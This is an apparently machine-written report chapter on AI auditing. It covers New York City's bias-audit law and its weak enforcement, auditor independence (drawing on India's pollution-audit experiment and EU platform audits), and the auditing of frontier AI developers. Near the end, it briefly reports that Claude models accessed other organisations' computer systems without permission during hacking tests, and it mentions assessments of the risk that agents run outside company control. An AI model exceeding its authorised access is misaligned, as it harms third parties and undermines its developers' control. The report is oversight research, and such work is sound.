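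Even a careful audit covers only one version of a system during one period, so the system still needs monitoring afterwards. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 95% of the incidents, and 77.1% showed no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

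These figures probably exaggerate the failure. A company that quietly fixes a fault may never appear in a public database, many of the incidents happened before the Act existed, and the researchers judged compliance largely by searching reports for keywords. Their measure of compliance also included how an incident was discovered, which accounts for much of the gap between the incidents that companies detected themselves, where 87.5% showed signs of compliance, and the others, where only 5.3% did. Companies' own monitoring records would be stronger evidence, including records of faults they fixed before anyone outside noticed.

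## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use certain tools must have an auditor calculate the impact ratios every year and must publish the results. By early November 2024, after more than a year of searching, researchers had found only 44 audit reports.

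### What employers must do

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if

- an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year
- the employer's website shows a summary of the results and the date when the employer began using the tool
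- the employer has told applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess

Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

These duties fall on the employer, although the vendor usually holds the model and the data. Groves and colleagues (2024) argue in *Auditing Work* that the duties fall on employers mainly because the city's jurisdiction is limited and few developers of hiring software are based in New York. The audit has no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor result unless discrimination law prevents it.

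Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

### How the rules narrowed the law

The City Council passed the law in November 2021 to take effect in January 2023. DCWP then published two drafts of the detailed rules, postponed the start twice and adopted the final version in April 2023. The law itself covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the rules, this happens only when an employer

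- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

Suppose a New York hospital buys the CV-ranking tool and combines its score with a recruiter's rating and a written test.

| How the hospital chooses whom to interview | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Tool 40%, recruiter 30%, test 30% | Yes, because the tool has the largest weight |
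| One third each | No, because the tool's weight equals the others |
| Tool 30%, recruiter 40%, test 30% | No |
| Any weights, but a low score from the tool excludes the applicant | Yes, because the score overrules everything else |

The hospital could therefore avoid the audit by changing a weight in its hiring policy, without changing the software. A smaller weight also doesn't always mean less influence. If the tool's scores typically differ by 20 points between applicants and the recruiter's ratings by 5, weights of 30% for the tool and 40% for the recruiter turn these into differences of 6 and 2 points in the total. The tool's scores would then affect who gets an interview more than the recruiter's ratings, but the hospital could still say that it gave the recruiter more weight.

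Other definitions exclude more tools. A "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific job, so the rules don't cover software that searches online profiles for people to invite to apply. The rules also cover a tool only if a computer determined at least some of its inputs or their importance. If the vendor's staff chose all of these themselves, the tool would need no audit, even if it unfairly deducted ten points for a career break.

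Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023 and analysed 46 public comments on the rules. DCWP's account partly supports their conclusion. The agency says it changed the definition after the first round of comments "to ensure greater focus", but it doesn't name the commenters who persuaded it, and it later widened the definition of machine learning. Some of the researchers were not neutral, because they had commented on the rules themselves as members of civil society organisations.

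### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

An employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish, so the study can't establish that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The last column of the table below shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

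| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but hasn't heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the audit | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if it is using the tool |
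| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous summary |

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has judged that the law doesn't cover it. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, so it doesn't imply that the employer broke the law. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 6% if 300 did. Nobody knows how many did, because employers don't have to tell the city that they use hiring software or explain why they think the law doesn't cover it.

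Null compliance also weakens the protection the law was supposed to give applicants. Two employers can use the same product but give it different weight in their hiring decisions, so that only one has to audit it. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no software, uses exempt software or is ignoring the law.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. The work took six people hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports (one report can cover several tools or jobs) and put the results into a single open dataset.

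This was difficult partly because the city keeps no central collection of audit results. Employers published them as documents, slide presentations or web pages. Some put each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers had to drop one report because its owner removed it before they had checked their data against it.

The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications. These figures aren't enough to calculate a compliance rate, since such software may only store CVs and schedule interviews, and some of the companies may not hire in New York. But they suggest that the published audits cover a small part of the hiring software in use.

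Most of the published results looked good. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues also found that most audits reported no apparent violations of the rule. But many applicants had not stated their sex or ethnic group, and the researchers found that the tools could often have violated the rule, depending on how those applicants fared. They also criticised audits that combined data without explaining how, used test data in questionable ways, or relied on measures that didn't match how employers use the tools.

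Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group with a position on hiring software. Because the team published its data and code, others can check the counts. The audits are harder to check because the law requires employers to publish only a summary. A reader can recalculate an impact ratio from the published numbers but can't tell whether the auditor received the right applicants' records.

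### How the city looked for violations

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Applicants who suspected a violation could contact the agency through its website or call 311, the city's general information line. This method works worst against employers that ignore the law completely, because applicants who aren't notified that an automated tool is being used may not know they have anything to report.

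DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination. The administration that introduced the law had given the agency no new resources for the work. DCWP had held public hearings and roundtables, published guidance and taken advice from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

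In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors called 311 with test complaints about hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

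The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. DCWP had also not investigated why the number was so low.

The Comptroller's auditors then repeated a compliance review that DCWP had carried out on 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one problem. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies published the results. DCWP had not used the Enforcement Workbook it had written for such reviews, and it had not consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

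The comparison is strong evidence that DCWP's reviews were superficial, because both teams looked at the same companies. Nobody had fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the comparison doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. DCWP had also taken the companies from Cornell University's and the ACLU's lists of published audits, so the review provides no evidence about the much larger group of employers that had published nothing.

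Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings. They add that DCWP's enforcement actions had been rare and poorly documented, and that the agency did not follow up to see whether companies had fixed the problems. It also did not routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year.

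### What DCWP agreed to change

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources explained its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to

- explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, and track each complaint from receipt to enforcement
- train staff in different divisions to handle these complaints
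- consult the technology office and review published audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits
- use interviews, system documents and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations

The agency refused to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller's auditors had identified, though it said it might look into some.

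These refusals leave the main weakness in place. Better complaint handling helps applicants who already suspect a violation, and annual monitoring covers employers whose audits the agency knows about. Neither would help the agency find an employer that has never published an audit or sent a notice.

DCWP may have more power to look for such employers than its critics assumed. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's report concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, because nothing in the law requires a complaint before the city can seek penalties or go to court. But the law doesn't require employers to send their audits to the city, so DCWP has to find out for itself who uses a covered tool.

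### Did enforcement follow in 2026?

Samuel Levine became DCWP's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026. Levine had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where he worked on alleged discrimination by AI, among other issues, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). He soon brought cases against many companies, but those the agency publicised concerned laws other than the bias audit law.

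DCWP sued the delivery company Motoclick over couriers' pay and settled with delivery apps for more than $5 million over minimum pay. It also won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties, plus nearly $1 million in restitution, against an employment agency that had charged jobseekers prohibited fees. That case did not involve bias audits, although Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies. Gibson Dunn's April review of DCWP's cases includes none under Local Law 144.

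In May, Levine (2026) gave the City Council a longer list in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, including a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin’ and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules. He didn't mention the hiring-tool law. The agency had 409 staff and approval to grow to 561, but he said the first new posts would go towards implementing major new laws.

In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's audit as the main development on Local Law 144. By autumn, DCWP was paying more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, advised companies to list their automated hiring tools along with their pricing models and chatbots. This advice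 is a law firm's warning about what DCWP might do and is not evidence of a case.

No fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have become public between January and early December 2026. DCWP may have sent warnings or started investigations without announcing them, but in its pay and fee cases it announced the companies' names and the amounts.

### Why did so few employers publish audits?

The law's definition of a covered tool probably explains much of the missing paperwork. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, states in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that companies can properly consider themselves outside the law if human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest that many companies reached this conclusion. The law may therefore not require much of the missing paperwork, although nobody has counted how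 many employers rely on this argument.

Local Law 144's rules essentially let companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* also points out. This problem is separate from the law's narrow definition, since a law with a narrow definition could still require companies to show a regulator that they fall outside it. How often employers decide wrongly is unknown. To find out, DCWP could choose 50 large employers at random, ask each which hiring software it uses and what weight it gives the results, and compare the answers with that employer's hiring records.

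The strongest evidence is for weak detection, because the Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint line and repeated DCWP's reviews. Weak detection explains why violations could continue unnoticed, but not the behaviour of employers that were legally exempt. The auditors' findings also don't show how many of the other employers would have published an audit if they had expected an inspection.

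Low fines alone are a less convincing explanation. Wright and colleagues calculate that a violation on every day of the year could cost up to $547,500, a substantial sum for many employers. But if an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught in a year, the expected fine is at most about $5,500. Raising the chance to 10% would increase that figure as much as multiplying the fine by ten. One auditor also told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether fines apply per candidate. If each applicant who received no notice counted as a separate violation, a large employer could owe far more.

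Employers also take a legal risk when they publish bad results. A rejected applicant or a regulator could use an impact ratio of 0.6 on a careers page to help bring a discrimination case, which may cost the employer much more than a fine under Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues note that no federal guidance protects employers from liability for results they publish under a local law. An employer might therefore avoid the audit, or commission one and withhold the results.

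The high published ratios fit this explanation, but they could have other causes. The tools may be fair by this measure, vendors may adjust them to stay above 0.8, or employers may stop using tools with poor results. DCWP could test for withholding by asking auditors for a confidential list of completed audits and comparing it with the published ones. The legal risk may be changing as federal agencies retreat from disparate-impact enforcement, though private plaintiffs and the city's human rights commission can still act.

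Some employers may have been willing to publish an audit but had trouble getting one done. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The auditors also disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. The interviews took place in the law's first six months, when this kind of auditing was new, and several auditors who had published audits declined to take part. Access to data may have improved since then, but the law still doesn't require vendors to cooperate.

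### What the law created

The case for Local Law 144 is that it created an audit practice and a public record where there had been almost nothing. Auditors now have a set of formulas, paying clients and an annual deadline. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black found only five companies with public results, as reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports. Gerchick's team searched for longer and in more places, so the two counts don't measure growth precisely, but clearly more audit results are public than before the law.

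Researchers have used these reports to find faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden, including the large numbers of applicants missing from the calculations. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but accept that it created a market for auditors and increased public information about some tools. Applicants in Europe may get less information under the EU AI Act, because a provider that assesses its own hiring tool doesn't have to publish its impact ratios.

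There is no good evidence yet that the law has made hiring fairer, and Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether it is reducing discrimination. The published audits come from employers that chose to comply, and nobody has comparable figures for the rest or for the years before the law. A rise in the average ratio could mean that tools had improved, or that employers with bad results had stopped publishing. City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could help if the researchers can get data from employers that have published nothing.

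Several fixes would be fairly easy to make. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting the audits in one place, in a standard format, and keeping old versions. The city could also require every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses and, if it claims to be exempt, how much weight it gives the results. Most declarations would need no further action, but DCWP could investigate a suspect one and prove it false. At present, an employer that has wrongly exempted itself looks the same as one that uses no software.

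## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the company be independent?

New York City's law requires an independent auditor but lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body usually chooses and pays it too.

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool hires an audit firm for €40,000 a year. The vendor decides which versions and job types the audit covers, which records the auditor sees, and whether to hire the firm again. If the firm hopes for four more yearly contracts, €160,000 of future income depends on the vendor. A critical report that lowers the chance of keeping those contracts from 90% to 60% would cost the firm €48,000 in expected income, more than this year's fee. Protecting its reputation gives the firm a reason to be rigorous, but other clients may prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

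*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment to find lessons for AI. It warns that a company can distort a hired consultant's work by controlling its publication, citing the audit of HireVue, a hiring-software company, by the consultancy ORCAA. It argues that an audit system needs rules on who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, which standards apply and what happens to the report.

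### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state's pollution control board. The system had safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

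Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the board. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

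| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

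Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just under it. The new system cut this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of the plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but ordinary audits reported that only 7% did.

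Better auditors can't explain the whole difference, because 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the team's research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties, which gave plants just over the limit little reason to cut pollution even when auditors reported it honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of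 cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. The new system also didn't make more plants submit audits. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report, although some of them may not have been required to.

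Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 the board extended random assignment and fixed fees to the whole state, using software so that officials couldn't influence who audited whom.

### What carries over to AI

A college could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. Some AI audits can be repeated in the same way. If an auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.82 for the hospital's CV tool, a second auditor with the same applicant records should also get 0.82. New York City could assign bias auditors at random, collect fixed fees from employers and recalculate a fifth of the results. Researchers had found 44 reports by November 2024, so this would have meant about nine recalculations.

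Recalculation would catch invented or careless figures, but it would repeat any mistake in the choice of measure. Two auditors who compared men with women would both miss the harm to people with career breaks. The second auditor would also need the version of the software that the first tested, so the vendor would have to keep it.

The accuracy bonus suits only rules that involve checking a number. If a rule requires a judgement, such as whether the vendor's remaining risks are acceptable, a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor would reward the first auditor for guessing the conventional answer.

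Random assignment is harder when systems are complicated and auditors are few. Learning how a company's software works can take months, which makes it difficult to change auditors every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but in a field with only a few, several might have to decline because they already advise the company or its competitors.

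### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover areas including complaint handling, advertising, child protection and the recommender algorithms that choose what users see. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor also recommends improvements. The companies publish the audit reports and their replies.

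The audited platform selects its own auditor. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, the platform must also follow set steps to verify that the auditor is capable and independent.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has an interest in the system as one of the auditors, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

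| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions on individual obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The overall verdicts look much worse. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative verdict, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall verdict. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

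These results don't look like Gujarat's, where auditors routinely reported that plants were within the limits. But nobody repeated a sample of the platform audits, so the rise in positive opinions could mean that platforms had improved or that auditors had become more lenient. The four services audited for the first time may also have affected the averages.

The third round is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

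These audits will soon cover the chatbot ChatGPT, which the European Commission classed as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The deadline for complying with the extra duties is the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

### What did the platform auditors test?

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviews most of the first-round reports and finds that auditors seldom interpreted the law. For its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the legal text as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints, for example, as 72 hours. Under the audit contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Auditors who accept a company's definitions check whether the company follows its own reading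 of the law.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook, EY accepted the ages users had entered themselves. For YouTube, EY reported that the system sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figure.

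KPMG was more open about the limits of its TikTok audit, saying it could not get enough evidence to determine whether changing the recommendation settings had worked throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received unfavourable conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones with no better evidence. This pattern gives auditors a reason not to disclose what they could not test.

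The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they described. The researchers also favour their own approach, in which auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. Still, their criticism is consistent with what the auditors wrote. In the YouTube report, Holznagel found a statement that EY gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. KPMG counted no negative opinions on recommender systems in 2025, but this is weak evidence of compliance if auditors still examined them in this way.

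Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate. Dependence on the client is only one possible cause. Another is that the law requires platforms to assess and reduce these risks but sets no benchmark, a difficulty that a randomly assigned auditor would also face. The contract between EY and Meta, Facebook's owner, is stronger evidence of a problem with independence, because it left Meta to define ambiguous terms in the law.

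### X replaces its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI for its first audit. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Among other gaps, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation and legal uncertainty. X hired BDO for the second round.

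BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. It was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors had withheld opinions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on the same grounds. This practice removes the auditor's opinion where regulators already suspect a problem. Holznagel finds no legal basis for it, and FTI's work shows that an auditor can examine a duty under investigation.

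Companies change auditors for ordinary reasons, and some EU audit rules require it, so X's change of auditor doesn't prove that it wanted a more lenient one. But X could predict that BDO would withhold these opinions. KPMG found that BDO gave no negative opinions on individual obligations, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

But a company's power to dismiss its auditor evidently doesn't prevent all criticism. Pornhub kept its auditor, FTI, after a negative opinion. Wikipedia also kept its auditor, and its share of negative opinions rose from zero in the first round to the highest of any service in the second. That share is partly due to KPMG's method, which counts one opinion on a whole article of the law as an opinion on each obligation in it.

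The Commission and national regulators searched the first reports for the most common risks, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). By December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the withheld opinions.

### What could make auditors more independent?

| Remedy | What it could achieve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Excludes unqualified auditors and lets a regulator expel bad ones | Gujarat's certified auditors still filed false readings |
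| Rotation | Limits how long an auditor depends on one client | Each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Assignment by a regulator | Stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor | Needs enough qualified firms without conflicts |
| Pooled fees | Separates the auditor's pay from the client's satisfaction | A public body must set the fee; Gujarat's was nearly twice the average price |
| Auditor liability | Makes a false report expensive | Auditors may withhold difficult opinions |
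| Published reports | Let outsiders compare audits and criticise them | Companies may remove sensitive details |
| Access and legal protection for outside researchers | Adds checks by people whom the company doesn't pay | Researchers choose their own topics and may mishandle data |

Requiring companies to change auditors periodically is a popular proposal, but it is uncertain how well it works. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat nominally required plants to change auditors every three years and still got false readings, since a plant could replace one lenient firm with another. Rotation would work better with a fixed term of several years during which the company could not dismiss the auditor without the regulator's consent. That would also have stopped X from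 replacing FTI after one critical report.

The UK gives its regulator more control. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can commission a "skilled person's report" on a company, or approve one that the company commissions (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). These reports are occasional, so Ofcom can focus on suspected problems, but they don't replace a yearly audit of every large platform.

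Outside researchers can test things that nobody asked an official auditor to examine. Raji and colleagues give the example of NIST, which for years regularly tested facial recognition without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside study, *Gender Shades*, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST didn't depend on the companies for fees, so financial independence alone doesn't ensure that an auditor examines the right things.

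The EU has adopted part of this remedy. In July 2025 the Commission set rules for giving vetted researchers access to the largest platforms' non-public data, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains. The researchers must belong to a recognised research institution, which excludes most journalists. Access to data is also different from the legal immunity that Raji and colleagues list among an auditor's possible privileges. A researcher who tests a hiring tool with invented applicants may still worry that the vendor will sue them for breaking its terms of use.

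Companies can reasonably object that a regulator might send them an auditor who also works for a competitor, or that a researcher might publish a security flaw before they can fix it. Guarding against these risks doesn't require letting the company choose its auditor. A regulator could let a company reject an assigned auditor for a documented conflict of interest, and require secure access to sensitive material. Legal protection for researchers could depend on their reporting security flaws privately first and keeping personal data safe.

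Regulators could now adopt most of the Gujarat system for bias audits and other tests with an agreed calculation. Random assignment would achieve less in the platform audits until the Commission sets clearer criteria for systemic risk. Until then, the Commission could forbid auditors from withholding opinions just because an investigation is open, and have a second firm repeat a sample of the tests.

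## How are the developers of the most capable AI models checked?

The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, come from a small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An auditor can mostly treat a CV-ranking tool as a finished product, because it does nothing until an employer runs it. A frontier model, however, can cause harm before its developer has sold it to anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission while being tested on their hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

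A safety test of the version customers use would have missed this problem, because the fault was in how Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had set them up.

### Why the audit covers the company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and others, recommends auditing a developer's safety and security practices as a whole. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. These risks depend on the company's software, hardware and governance together, and some arise even if the company never releases the model.

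Security is the clearest example of what an auditor can't assess by questioning a model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. An auditor can't learn from the model's answers how many employees are able to download the weights.

Companies also use their own models internally, often with access that no customer would get. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the risk of "rogue deployment", roughly, agents running outside the company's control. To assess this risk, an evaluator needs to know which systems the agents can reach and who reads the logs.

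The evidence of safety decisions is in emails and meeting minutes. An auditor has to use them to find out who could delay a launch, what that person knew at the time, and whether anyone overruled them.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show they meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta declined.

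Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with acceptance criteria it set in advance. It must finish this process before it puts the model on the EU market, and then sends a report to the AI Office. The AI Office can also request further information and run its own evaluation of the model.

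The frontier developer chooses its own acceptance criteria, much as the CV vendor chooses its own threshold for the impact ratio. But the developer has to explain its choice to a regulator before the sale, while the vendor has to do so only if an authority asks.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to assess the model, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

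Signatories must assign responsibility for four tasks: overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. This resembles the "three lines" that internal auditors use, with the board's oversight added. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power.

Signatories need outside assurance about their processes only "as appropriate", so a signatory can comply by having outsiders test its model while its own staff check everything else.

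### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean a two-week test of a chatbot or a year spent inside the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell these audits apart. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system at AAL-1 to continuous checking at AAL-4.

| Level | Scope and access | What readers still take on trust | Recommendation |
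|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, using much information that the company supplies | Much of what the company told the auditor | Baseline for frontier AI now |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The relevant systems, processes and risks across the company, with few untested assumptions | That the company has not carried out a serious deception | Research, because it is not yet feasible |
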